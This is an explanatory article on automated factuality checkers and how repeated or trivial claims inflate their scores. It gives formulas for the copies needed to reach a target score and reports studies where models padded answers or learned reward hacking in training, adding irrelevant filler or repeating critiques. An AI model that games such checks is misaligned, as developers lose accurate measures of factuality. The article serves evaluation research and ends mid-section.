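# What factuality checkers miss when they count a repeated claim once

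## How claim-by-claim factuality checkers work and where repetition enters

An automated factuality checker estimates how much of a text the available evidence supports. Developers use such checkers mostly on the long answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where one paragraph can mix correct statements with invented ones. Most checkers split the text into short claims, look up evidence for each, give each a verdict, and report the share that the evidence supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this method decompose-then-verify in *CORE*. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *ElementCheck*, but they describe decompose-then-verify as the method that existing evaluation of long texts relies on.

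Checkers split text into individual claims because larger units are too coarse for a yes-or-no verdict. In the ChatGPT-written biographies examined in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones.

### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose the residents of Eastmere, an invented town, receive a leaflet urging them to save the public swimming pool from closure. Part of it runs:

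> Eastmere Pool opened in 1974 and is 25 metres long. Four local schools hold swimming lessons there. It makes a profit. Don't let the council close it!

The checker first extracts the claims, usually with a language model that follows written instructions. A claim here is a single checkable statement, which papers also call an atomic fact, atomic claim or subclaim. The first sentence yields two claims (the opening year and the length), and the second and third yield one each. The fourth is an appeal, so an extractor that leaves out unverifiable material returns nothing for it.

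Each claim then has to make sense alone, because the later steps handle it without the rest of the leaflet. "It makes a profit" is useless as a search query until "it" is replaced with "Eastmere Pool". Researchers call this decontextualization, and replacing pronouns is the easy part. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark an accurate sentence false. Metropolitansky and Larson also want the source text to entail every extracted claim, meaning that it guarantees the claim's truth, and the claims together to cover everything verifiable in the text.

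The checker then gathers evidence. FActScore's automated version retrieves passages from Wikipedia. VeriScore, a later checker, sends each claim to Google Search and keeps up to ten results. In the leaflet example, the evidence is the council's published records.

A language model then compares each claim with its evidence. The records confirm the opening year, the length and the school lessons, but they show that the pool loses money every year, so the model marks the profit claim as unsupported. Combining the verdicts gives three supported claims out of four, or 75%.

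An unsupported claim need not be false, and in practice the evidence rarely refutes a claim. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore therefore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". In the Eastmere example, every unsupported claim is false, because the records either confirm or refute each claim.

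These steps take a fair amount of computation. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VeriFastScore* that, for an average answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes 14 extraction calls, which produce 23 claims, and then runs 23 searches and 23 verification calls. The whole process takes about 100 seconds.

### Factual precision, and which claims it counts

The percentage at the end has a standard name, factual precision, and the definition that Min and colleagues gave in 2023 is still the reference point. Let *y* be a text, *A* the list of atomic facts in it, and *C* a knowledge source that users consider reliable. Then

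**factual precision of *y* = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of facts in *A*)**

A language model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over all the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues checked biographies against English Wikipedia. When human annotators did the checking, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%.

The definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact in the list carries equal weight, and that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. It places no matching condition on the list of facts from the text, so those facts may overlap. Because each entry has equal weight, a fact listed twice has twice the influence on the score.

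Precision also ignores what a text leaves out, so a biography with only two facts, both correct, scores 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended reporting the average number of facts and the rate at which a model declines to answer alongside the score.

The fraction has changed little since. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates it with the same three assumptions. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses VeriScore's extraction procedure and again defines precision as the fraction of supported claims, but measures completeness separately. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) presents FActScore as a short algorithm that extracts claims, verifies each one and averages the verdicts.

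Checkers differ more in what they extract. FActScore splits sentences into very small claims. Min and colleagues show one sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia, which lists television programmes she appeared in, broken into eight atomic facts, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". SAFE, a 2024 checker, borrowed FActScore's extraction prompt. Song and colleagues objected that both checkers extract everything, including opinions and hypotheticals, and so can penalise a model for statements nobody could verify.

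VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it. It therefore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim and leaves out advice, fiction and personal opinion. Three human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore's final score combines precision with a recall term that depends on how many supported claims a response contains.

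Splitting a text into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that an extractor could split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim about each state's ban, then go on to extract "California exists". The number of claims in a text therefore depends partly on the extractor, and so does any score that divides by that number.

### Where a restatement becomes a second claim

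Suppose the Eastmere leaflet has one more sentence: "The pool takes in more money than it spends." A human reader would recognise this as the profit claim in other words. A typical checker adds it to the list as a fifth claim, marks it unsupported too, and lowers the score from 75% to 60%.

Extraction usually runs sentence by sentence, so a claim repeated in two sentences can be extracted twice. FActScore's automated extractor splits a text into sentences and passes each one separately to a language model. VeriScore's prompts include up to three sentences before the current one and one after, but only to resolve references such as "it" and "there". The model still extracts claims from the current sentence alone. Rajendhran and colleagues describe VeriScore's extractor as receiving the full response for context. The program then joins the lists from all the sentences into one. Jiang and colleagues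 identify the weak point as the lack of any step that checks the whole collection for entries with the same meaning. In their example, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score.

The papers' notation can obscure how a checker counts repeated claims. Min and colleagues define a *list* of facts, which can hold the same item twice. Song and colleagues write of a *set* of claims, and a mathematical set contains each element only once. Under a strict reading, two word-for-word copies would therefore merge, but two paraphrases would still count as two.

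Claims can also overlap when the writer has repeated nothing. SAFE extracted four claims from a text about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The fourth claim more or less contains the other three. Song and colleagues' annotators complained about such lists, which let one piece of information count several times in the final score.

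Some checkers extract claims from the whole response at once. VeriFastScore extracts and verifies all claims in a single pass, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also prompts a model to extract as many claims as possible from a whole response. A model given the entire text could list a restated claim only once, but nothing guarantees this. ElementCheck starts from whole sentences instead of small claims, which avoids the Longwood House problem but still leaves a restated sentence as a second item to verify.

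Some researchers remove duplicates, but they differ in how widely they look for them. In their comparison of extraction methods, Metropolitansky and Larson deleted duplicates that a method had produced for the same sentence but kept those from different sentences. This reduced the total from 73,681 claims to 73,229, or by 0.6%. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI search agents, instructs a model to look across all the extracted claims, keep one of any that convey the same fact, even in different words, and delete the rest.

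### Three versions of one leaflet

Comparing these practices requires two ways of counting. A **claim instance** is one occurrence of a claim in a text, so a claim that the text states six times has six instances. A **distinct claim** counts once, however often and in whatever words the text states it. Each way of counting has its own precision:

- **Raw precision** = supported claim instances ÷ all claim instances
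- **Deduplicated precision** = supported distinct claims ÷ all distinct claims

A checker that never removes duplicates reports raw precision.

Now take the whole Eastmere leaflet. It makes ten distinct claims, eight true and two false:

1. Eastmere Pool contains water. (true)
2. The pool opened in 1974. (true)
3. The pool is 25 metres long. (true)
4. The council owns the pool. (true)
5. The pool opens seven days a week. (true)
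6. Four local schools hold swimming lessons at the pool. (true)
7. The council replaced the pool's boiler in 2021. (true)
8. The council will vote on closure in March. (true)
9. The pool makes a profit. (false: it loses money every year)
10. The nearest other public pool is 40 miles away. (false: it is nine miles away)

The first is a trivial claim, which is almost certain to be true of anything in the subject area. Nearly every swimming pool contains water, so a resident of Eastmere learns nothing from reading that one does.

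**Text A** states each claim once. It includes the sentences "Eastmere Pool contains water", "The council replaced the boiler in 2021" and "The pool makes a profit".

**Text B** is Text A with ten more statements of the trivial claim scattered through it, such as "There is water in the pool," "The pool has water in it," and "You will find water in Eastmere Pool."

**Text C** is Text A plus five more statements of the profit claim. The first three are "Eastmere Pool runs at a profit," "The pool takes in more money than it spends," and "This is a pool that earns more than it costs."

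Assume an ideal checker that extracts exactly one claim instance per statement and never gets a verdict wrong. The scores are then a matter of counting:

| | Claim instances | Supported instances | Raw precision | Deduplicated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10 | 8 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Text B | 20 | 18 | 18/20 = 90% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Text C | 15 | 8 | 8/15 = 53% | 8/10 = 80% |

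Text B scores ten points higher than Text A because it mentions water ten more times. It tells readers nothing new and still contains both false claims. Anyone can raise a raw score this way, and Jiang and colleagues have trained language models to do it. No one can detect the repetition from the raw score alone, because a leaflet with ten different claims, nine of them true, would also score 90%.

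Deduplicated precision prevents that trick, because extra copies no longer count. But it also ignores repeats of a false claim. A resident would read the false profit claim once in Text A and six times in Text C, yet both leaflets score 80%.

That difference may matter because people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* reports the effect for both true and false statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies and found a small effect, a standardised difference of 0.37 after correction for small-study effects.

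Raw precision lowers Text C's score to 53%, but the same arithmetic raises Text B's, and a leaflet with seven different false claims among fifteen would also get 53%. Min and colleagues cautioned that FActScore may not suit human writing that involves intentional or implicit deception, and a leaflet that keeps repeating a false claim about profit could well be writing of that kind. The checker's builder can either count every repetition, which lets a writer inflate the score at will, or count each claim once, which gives all three leaflets the same score.

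## How repeated and trivial claims raise the score

The arithmetic behind Text B's ten extra points applies to any text and any true claim. A writer can use it to calculate how many copies of the claim are needed to reach a chosen score.

### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose a text contains *n* claim instances and the evidence supports *s* of them, so its raw precision is *s*/*n*. A writer now adds *r* copies of a supported claim. Each copy adds one to both counts, and the score becomes

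**(s + r) ÷ (n + r)**

The new score exceeds the old one by r(n − s) ÷ [n(n + r)], which is positive whenever *s* is less than *n*. Copying a supported claim therefore raises the score of every text that contains at least one unsupported claim.

When a writer adds supported claims, even repeated or trivial ones, the number of unsupported claims, *n* − *s*, stays the same, so their share of the total shrinks. Text A has two unsupported claims among ten, or 20%, while Text B has two among twenty, or 10%. Repetition can't reduce this share to zero, so the biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" earns a perfect score only if it says nothing false.

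To find how many copies lift a text to a target score *t*, set the new score equal to *t* and solve for *r*:

**r = (t·n − s) ÷ (1 − t)**

| Target score | Copies needed from 5 supported claims of 10 | Copies needed from 8 of 10 (Text A) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 10 |
| 95% | 90 | 30 |
| 99% | 490 | 190 |

Gaining the last few points takes many repeated claims. A human reader would stop reading a leaflet long before the fortieth mention of water, but a checker that doesn't detect repetition processes every mention, and a language model can write them all in seconds.

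Copies of an unsupported claim raise only the denominator, so the score falls to *s* ÷ (*n* + *r*), which for Text C is 8/15, or 53%. Repeating a supported claim easily offsets this penalty. With *s* = 8, *n* = 15 and a target of 80%, the formula gives 20 copies, so 20 more mentions of water would return Text C to Text A's score, with the false profit claim still in it six times.

A language model often lacks the information to determine whether a claim is true, so repeating the claim may raise or lower the expected score. Suppose a text has *n* claims, *s* of them supported, and the model adds *r* repeats of a claim that has probability *q* of being supported. The expected score is then (*s* + *qr*) ÷ (*n* + *r*), which is higher than *s*/*n* only when *q* is larger than *s*/*n*, meaning that the repeated claim is more likely to be supported than the text's average claim. Trivial claims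 are the most likely to be supported, which is why padding tends to combine them with repetition.

### Scores that reward detail

Precision doesn't measure what a text leaves out, so developers have added measures that also increase with the number of supported claims. These measures are easier to inflate by repeating claims than precision is.

VeriScore's version, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them are supported, its precision is *S*/*T* and its recall is min(1, *S*/*K*), where *K* is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. *K* is usually the median number of claims that a checker extracts from answers to the same set of prompts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues used *K* = 20 for biographies when they re-ran five methods for training models to be more factual (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*,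 2026).

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a second measure, a training reward whose main term is *S* ÷ (1 + *T*). This is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims.

Applied to the three leaflets, with *K* = 20, the measures come out as follows:

| | S | T | Precision | Recall | F1@20 | S ÷ (1 + T) |
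|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Text B | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Text C | 8 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Text B scores 10 points higher than Text A on precision and 37 points higher on F1@20. Its recall is more than twice Text A's, although it gives residents no additional information.

As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, F1@K simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*), so each copy of a true claim adds two to the numerator and one to the denominator. This raises the score even when the text contains no errors. With *K* = 20, a text of ten true claims scores 20/30, or 0.67. Stating each claim twice raises the score to 40/40, or 1.00. Raw precision is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't reward the repetition. Once *S* reaches *K*, recall stays at 1, and further copies can raise the score only by raising precision.

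The choice of *K* therefore determines how much padding can raise the score. With *K* = 5, Text A already has full recall, and Text B's advantage in F1 shrinks from 37 points to 6. *K* also depends on which collection of answers researchers take the median from. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with values of *K* from 5 to 29, and their untrained model's F1@K fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

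The training term also grows with the number of claims when precision is fixed. A single true claim scores 0.50, and ten true claims score 0.91. A model trained on this term always has a small incentive to produce more claims, and the formula treats a reworded claim the same as a new one.

### Why exact-match filters are not enough

One line of code can remove exact duplicates, but it would keep both "There is water in the pool" and "The pool has water in it" unless the extractor rewrote them identically. The clean-up that Metropolitansky and Larson applied within single sentences would also miss this repetition, because the two claims come from separate sentences.

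Even a typing error is enough to make VeriScore count a claim twice. Amatya and colleagues print part of its claim list for a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers. In one entry she is "a community leader" and in the next "an community leader", and VeriScore counted both as supported. A third entry, that she was an activist, is arguably a separate claim, but comparing strings could not settle whether it is.

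### Models tuned to write padding

The formulas show how copying claims can raise the score if the checker's verdicts are right. Jiang and colleagues tested this with real models and checkers. The first half of their study covers the attack, which uses repeated or trivial claims to raise the score. Their remedy is to remove duplicates with a filter that selects unique and informative claims.

They first asked gpt-3.5-turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about the footballer Adil Rami, followed by paraphrases of the same fact. The model wrote that Rami is a professional football player, that he is part of a football squad, and that he is a player in a football league.

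Next they built models that pad even when asked only for a biography. For each of two styles, they wrote sample texts about five people by hand. They put the samples into a prompt and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write five more texts in that style for each person in their data. The data covered 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages, chosen to spread evenly over nationalities and levels of fame. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2 to produce these texts in response to the ordinary biography request that Min and colleagues had used.

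The trivial style consists of statements true of nearly anyone. Examples from the sample texts are that Adil Rami can move, that Song Kang will not live forever and that Toyoko Tokiwa has weight. The repetitive style consists of restating one easy fact. The sample for the actress Kalki Koechlin has twenty sentences about her being Indian, no two worded alike, so an exact-match filter would remove none of them. Some of these paraphrases also differ in meaning. Being an Indian citizen does not entail being of Indian descent, so a careful checker could accept one sentence and reject the other.

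The two styles overlap. Both prompts use the same instruction, which asks for trivially true facts and allows the model to repeat them in paraphrase, and only the samples differ. The trivial samples also contain repetition, such as a short text that states twice that Koechlin exists. The results are therefore good evidence that padding raises the score, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain comes from triviality and how much from repetition.

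These scores are not corrected for padding. "Finer claims" is FActScore with a different extraction prompt that splits sentences into smaller pieces. GPT-2 has no column for ordinary answers because the study does not report those scores.

| Subject and checker | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 35.4% |
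| Biographies, finer claims | 53.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 40.5% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 49.5% | 39.5% |

Mistral's FActScore on biographies rose by 29 points when they were padded with trivial claims and by 24 when they were padded with repeated ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 28 points higher when it wrote only trivia than Mistral did with unpadded biographies. Changing the extraction prompt or the evidence source made little difference to this pattern.

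The gains are much smaller in the other subjects, at about 7 points or less. This is expected from the arithmetic, because Mistral's ordinary answers on culture, geography and medicine already score around 80% and so contain fewer unsupported claims to dilute.

Repetitive GPT-2 is the exception, scoring 35.4% on biographies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must know at least something about a person before it can gain by repeating a fact about them. This fits the condition on *q* above. "This person exists" is safe for any name, but a nationality is a guess if the name barely appeared in the model's training data, and repeating a wrong guess twenty times produces twenty unsupported claims. The study did not test this explanation separately, so it remains a hypothesis. It is also unclear whether repetition raised or lowered GPT-2's score, because there is no score for its ordinary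 biographies. On geography, repetitive GPT-2 scored 80.7%, higher than its own trivial answers.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding can make a damaged text score higher than the original. They took ordinary answers, kept the claims that FActScore had marked as supported, and had gpt-3.5-turbo falsify each one with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the claims back into prose, and they then appended sentences from the padding models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the damaged texts scored higher than the clean ones.

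A damaged text needs little repetition to outscore Mistral's ordinary biographies, which score only 54%. The procedure appears to leave out whatever was unsupported in the original, so about half the claims in a damaged text should still be true. If 10 of its 20 claims are true, adding two copies of a true claim makes that 12 of 22, or about 55%. The ranking is still wrong, because the higher-scoring text contains falsehoods that the researchers planted.

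Jiang and colleagues published the study in July 2025 in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, but the models they tuned were already old, with GPT-2 dating from 2019 and Mistral-7B from 2023. Mistral-7B also extracted and verified the claims, although its scores closely tracked those of gpt-3.5-turbo. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model would gain. A more accurate model has fewer errors to dilute, so it can gain less raw precision, but it can still raise its F1@K by repeating correct claims.

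### Phrases with no content at all

Padding can also inflate scores from factuality metrics that don't count claims, but for a different reason. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that compare a summary with its source document and return a single number. Most are specially trained models, and one is a rating requested directly from GPT-4o-mini.

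To find phrases that might raise a summary's score, the researchers looked for word pairs typical of the summaries that each metric ranked in its top fifth. This gave them the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary contains information from the document. Neither conveys a fact about the document's subject.

On four of the metrics, either phrase on its own scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summary it replaced. Adding a phrase to the end of a real summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's factual errors did. In one hand-picked case, the score for the claim that water exhibits "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 after the fragment was added. The GPT-4o-mini rating barely changed.

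Another test comes closer to Text B. Ramprasad and Wallace appended random sentences from the source document to summaries that contained errors. The added sentences were accurate but did not correct the errors. Scores still rose on four of the six metrics, often by as much as they did for a real correction.

No formula explains these gains. The trained metrics seem to have learned that certain wordings go with accurate summaries, so removing duplicate claims would not protect them. The study shows that padding is a problem for factuality scores in general, but this is only indirect evidence about claim-by-claim checkers, and the size of the effect does not carry over to them.

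### Whether training finds the trick unprompted

In all these experiments, someone set out to inflate the score. Developers also use factuality scores to train models, and a model trained this way may learn to pad its answers without being asked. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises in a way the designers did not intend.

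Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way, with a faster version of VeriScore supplying the counts. Their full reward for a properly formatted answer is

**S ÷ (1 + T) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)**

The second term rewards detail. In the third, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model, to guard against answers that are accurate but useless. The weights λ and μ set how much these two terms count. Chen and colleagues trained versions with different terms included and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. The win rate in the last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

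| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
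| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision plus detail has the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. When the researchers examined its answers, they found that it had inflated its precision and its number of supported claims with general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

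Adding the judge brought the win rate back above 50%, but putting more weight on detail reversed that gain. The three leaflets suggest why. Text B scores 0.13 higher than Text A on the first term alone, while the judge's approval adds 0.10. Under these weights, padding would raise an answer's score even if the answer lost the judge's approval as a result.

All of this is evidence of irrelevant claims. The facts about immigration law were all different, so removing duplicates would not remove any of them. Chen and colleagues did not count distinct claims, so some of the 38.3 supported claims per answer may be restatements, but their results contain no evidence of this.

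Amatya and colleagues independently studied the same reward. They call a claim filler if the evidence supports it but it does not address the prompt. One model, prompted for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer earned 0.93 from the precision term. The same model, prompted about a humorist called Shaolin, wrote about the Shaolin Temple and earned 0.84. Across biographies, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims.

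Filtering out claims that a language model judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual prompts. These figures are upper bounds, because the filter appears to have removed some relevant claims too. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 claims by hand, and among the claims on which they agreed, they confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals.

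The falls also don't show that training caused the filler. The model lost 6.8 points on biographies and 12.7 on the general prompts before training with Chen and colleagues' reward, and 4.1 and 15.3 after it. Language models seem to produce filler anyway, especially about people they know little about, and that filler raises the reward. The reproduction is also a weak test of what full training would do, because it ran for about a tenth of the original number of steps and the average reward hardly changed.

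Very short answers can also get a high precision score. FAITH, one of the five methods, had learned from short question-and-answer data and replied to requests for biographies with about three words. It had the highest precision of any method on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. F1@K gives such answers a low score because their recall is close to zero. However, as Text B shows, switching from precision to F1@K makes it easier to raise the score by repeating claims.

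Direct evidence on whether factuality training increases repetition is scarce, and in the one count available, repetition fell. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, gemma-2b, with FactAlign, which marks answers as desirable if their F1@100 is high enough. Copies of true claims raise that measure, so the model could in principle have learned to repeat itself. Instead, the share of answers containing a sentence that appeared at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, and the average answer shrank from 705 words to 593. Small models often get stuck repeating themselves even without an incentive, and training made this less common here. This was a single run, and a count of repeated sentences would miss paraphrases.

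The clearest case of a model learning to repeat itself comes from a neighbouring field, reward modelling. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write critiques of them and choose the better one. Part of the reward depended on how well the critiques matched human-written ones, which another language model measured as an F1 score. Late in a long training run, the model learned to write the same critique again and again. Its outputs became excessively long and this part of the reward climbed, while its choices between answers got worse.

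Nobody had prompted the model to repeat itself. If the scoring model counted every copy of a matching critique as another match, repetition would have raised precision as it does for Text B, although the researchers do not explain the mechanism. They describe the episode in a few sentences of an appendix, without figures, and critiques are not factual claims. The episode shows that a model can learn to repeat itself in training when repetition raises its score, but not how often this happens with factuality checkers. In an earlier attempt, when the reward measured only recall, the model had learned to produce far too many critiques. Wang and colleagues responded to the repetition by adding an instruction to the scoring prompt to check first whether the same argument appears more than once.

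## How duplicate claims are found and removed

A checker's builder has to decide what counts as a duplicate before the checker can remove any. Paraphrases, such as the profit claims in Text C, are easy to classify. "Four local schools hold swimming lessons at the pool" and "Schools use the pool" are harder because they overlap, but the first contains more information. The common tests for sameness each get different pairs wrong.

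### Four tests for sameness

The test that needs the least computation compares claims as strings, usually after some tidying. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. To avoid writing two articles on one subject, their software removes punctuation and capitalization from subject names, so that "U.S." and "US" become the same string. In the largest run, this step cut 12.5 million candidate names to 2.3 million. Tidying doesn't help with paraphrased claims, such as the statements about water. The test also occasionally merges things that are different. Two places both written as "Dresden" become one entry in LLMpedia, and two claims that "Dresden has a railway station" would merge even if one was about the Dresden in Germany and the other about the one in Maine.

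Embeddings can catch paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software measures how close two embeddings are, often as a cosine similarity with a maximum of 1, and treats pairs above some threshold as duplicates. But "She was born in 1961" and "She was born in 1962" differ by only one digit, so their embeddings may be closer together than those of two paraphrases. If they are, any threshold low enough to merge the paraphrases will also merge the birth years. That merge hides an error, because at least one of the years must be wrong. If 1961 is correct, the pair has a raw precision of 50%, and after the merge it scores 100% or 0%, depending on which claim the software keeps.

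LLMpedia uses embeddings more cautiously. When two names have a cosine similarity above 0.90, it uses a language model to compare roughly the first 30 words of each article and determine whether the subjects are the same. A claim checker could likewise use embeddings to find likely duplicates and a more careful test to decide whether they match.

That more careful test is usually entailment. Natural language inference (NLI) models take two sentences and classify whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The two birth years contradict each other, so an accurate model does not treat them as duplicates.

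Under two-way entailment, two claims are duplicates only if each entails the other. This is close to what people usually mean by "the same claim", but it counts "Four local schools hold swimming lessons at the pool" and "Schools use the pool" as separate claims, so a writer can still earn extra credit by stating one fact at several levels of detail.

One-way entailment treats two claims as duplicates if either entails the other. It typically errs by merging a correct general claim with an incorrect specific one. For example, if a leaflet says in one place that the pool opened in the 1970s and in another that it opened in 1973, the test treats the two claims as duplicates even if only the first is true.

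| Test | Typical error | Work for *n* claims | Work for 23 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Misses paraphrases | *n* lookups | 23 |
| Embedding similarity | Merges claims that differ in one detail, such as a year | *n* embeddings and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 quick comparisons | 23 and 253 |
| Two-way entailment | Keeps general and specific versions of one fact | up to *n*(*n* − 1) model judgements | 506 |
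| One-way entailment | Merges a true general claim with a false specific one | up to *n*(*n* − 1) model judgements | 506 |

The last column uses 23 claims because VeriScore extracts that many from an average answer. Doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a text with 100 claims needs up to 9,900 entailment judgements. Most NLI models are small enough to process hundreds of pairs in one batch, so the 506 judgements for 23 claims take little time. Sending each pair to a large language model would cost far more than verifying the 23 claims.

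### Small error rates across many pairs

Comparing more pairs also produces more mistakes. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) tested several off-the-shelf NLI models on pairs of texts built from Wikipedia summaries, half of them entailments and half not. The model bart-large-mnli found 99.5% of the entailments, but 83% of the pairs it flagged were correct, so it wrongly flagged about one in five of the non-entailing pairs. The model nli-roberta-base wrongly flagged about 2.6% of them, but it missed nearly 10% of the entailments.

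If the 2.6% rate carried over to an answer with 23 claims, the model would report about 13 false entailments among its 506 judgements, and a one-way test would act on all of them. A two-way test makes a false merge only when the model is wrong in both directions. If those errors were independent, the test would make about one false merge in every six answers, but it would miss about 18% of true duplicates. However, a model that wrongly reports entailment in one direction probably often does so in the other, so the advantage is likely to be smaller. The rates are rough because Huang's test pairs are synthetic and also cover two other tasks.

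Huang then trained a model specifically for this task. It reached 99.1% accuracy on the same test set, but only 72.0% on MultiNLI, a standard benchmark where the off-the-shelf models scored between 81% and 94%. Because the training and test pairs came from the same procedure, the high score is weak evidence of how the model would handle claims from another extractor.

A checker can add another error when it combines its pairwise judgements. Huang puts two claims in the same cluster whenever either entails the other. Taken literally, that rule can join unrelated claims through a trivial one. For example, the claims about Eastmere Pool's opening year and its new boiler both entail that the pool exists. If the extractor also lists "Eastmere Pool exists" as a claim, all three end up in one cluster.

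### Language models as judges of sameness

Some developers give a large language model written rules instead of using NLI models. The *DailyReport* prompt tells the model to remove reworded duplicates from across a document, but not to treat claims as duplicates if they focus on different aspects of a subject or contain different data or details. A model that follows this rule will keep both birth years. When claims are duplicates, the prompt says to keep the concise version if it contains the whole fact, and otherwise the more complete one. One request handles the entire list, so the number of requests doesn't grow with the number of pairs, but the model has to compare every claim with every other in a single pass.

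*CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for legal fact-checking, has a model judge pairs of claims instead. Its 8,987 claims at that stage would have made about 40 million pairs, so its developers compared only claims generated from the same court case. They found 1,568 redundant pairs and, with a separate prompt, 90 contradictory ones. Resolving both kinds removed 1,404 claims, or 16%. The model that wrote the claims produced this many overlaps even though it was instructed to avoid unnecessary claims, so instructing an extractor not to repeat claims is a weak safeguard.

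Another approach is to grade the extractor on whether it produces duplicate claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a rubric that includes a uniqueness score. If a sentence states that Microsoft and Google released AI chatbots, a list with one claim per company scores 1, and the same list with "AI chatbots were released by Microsoft and Google" added scores 0.

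A judge that reads the whole list can also catch redundancy that pairwise tests miss. Suppose the Eastmere leaflet added that the pool was 47 years old when the council replaced its boiler. This follows from the opening year and the boiler's date together, but not from either alone, and neither date follows from the pool's age. An entailment test on each pair therefore finds no redundancy, although the third claim adds no information.

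### How Core chooses which claims to keep

Core, the filter that Jiang and colleagues built, runs between extraction and verification. It takes a list of claims from any extractor and returns a shorter one. Core uses one-way entailment to look for the best selection of claims in which no claim entails another, without forming clusters.

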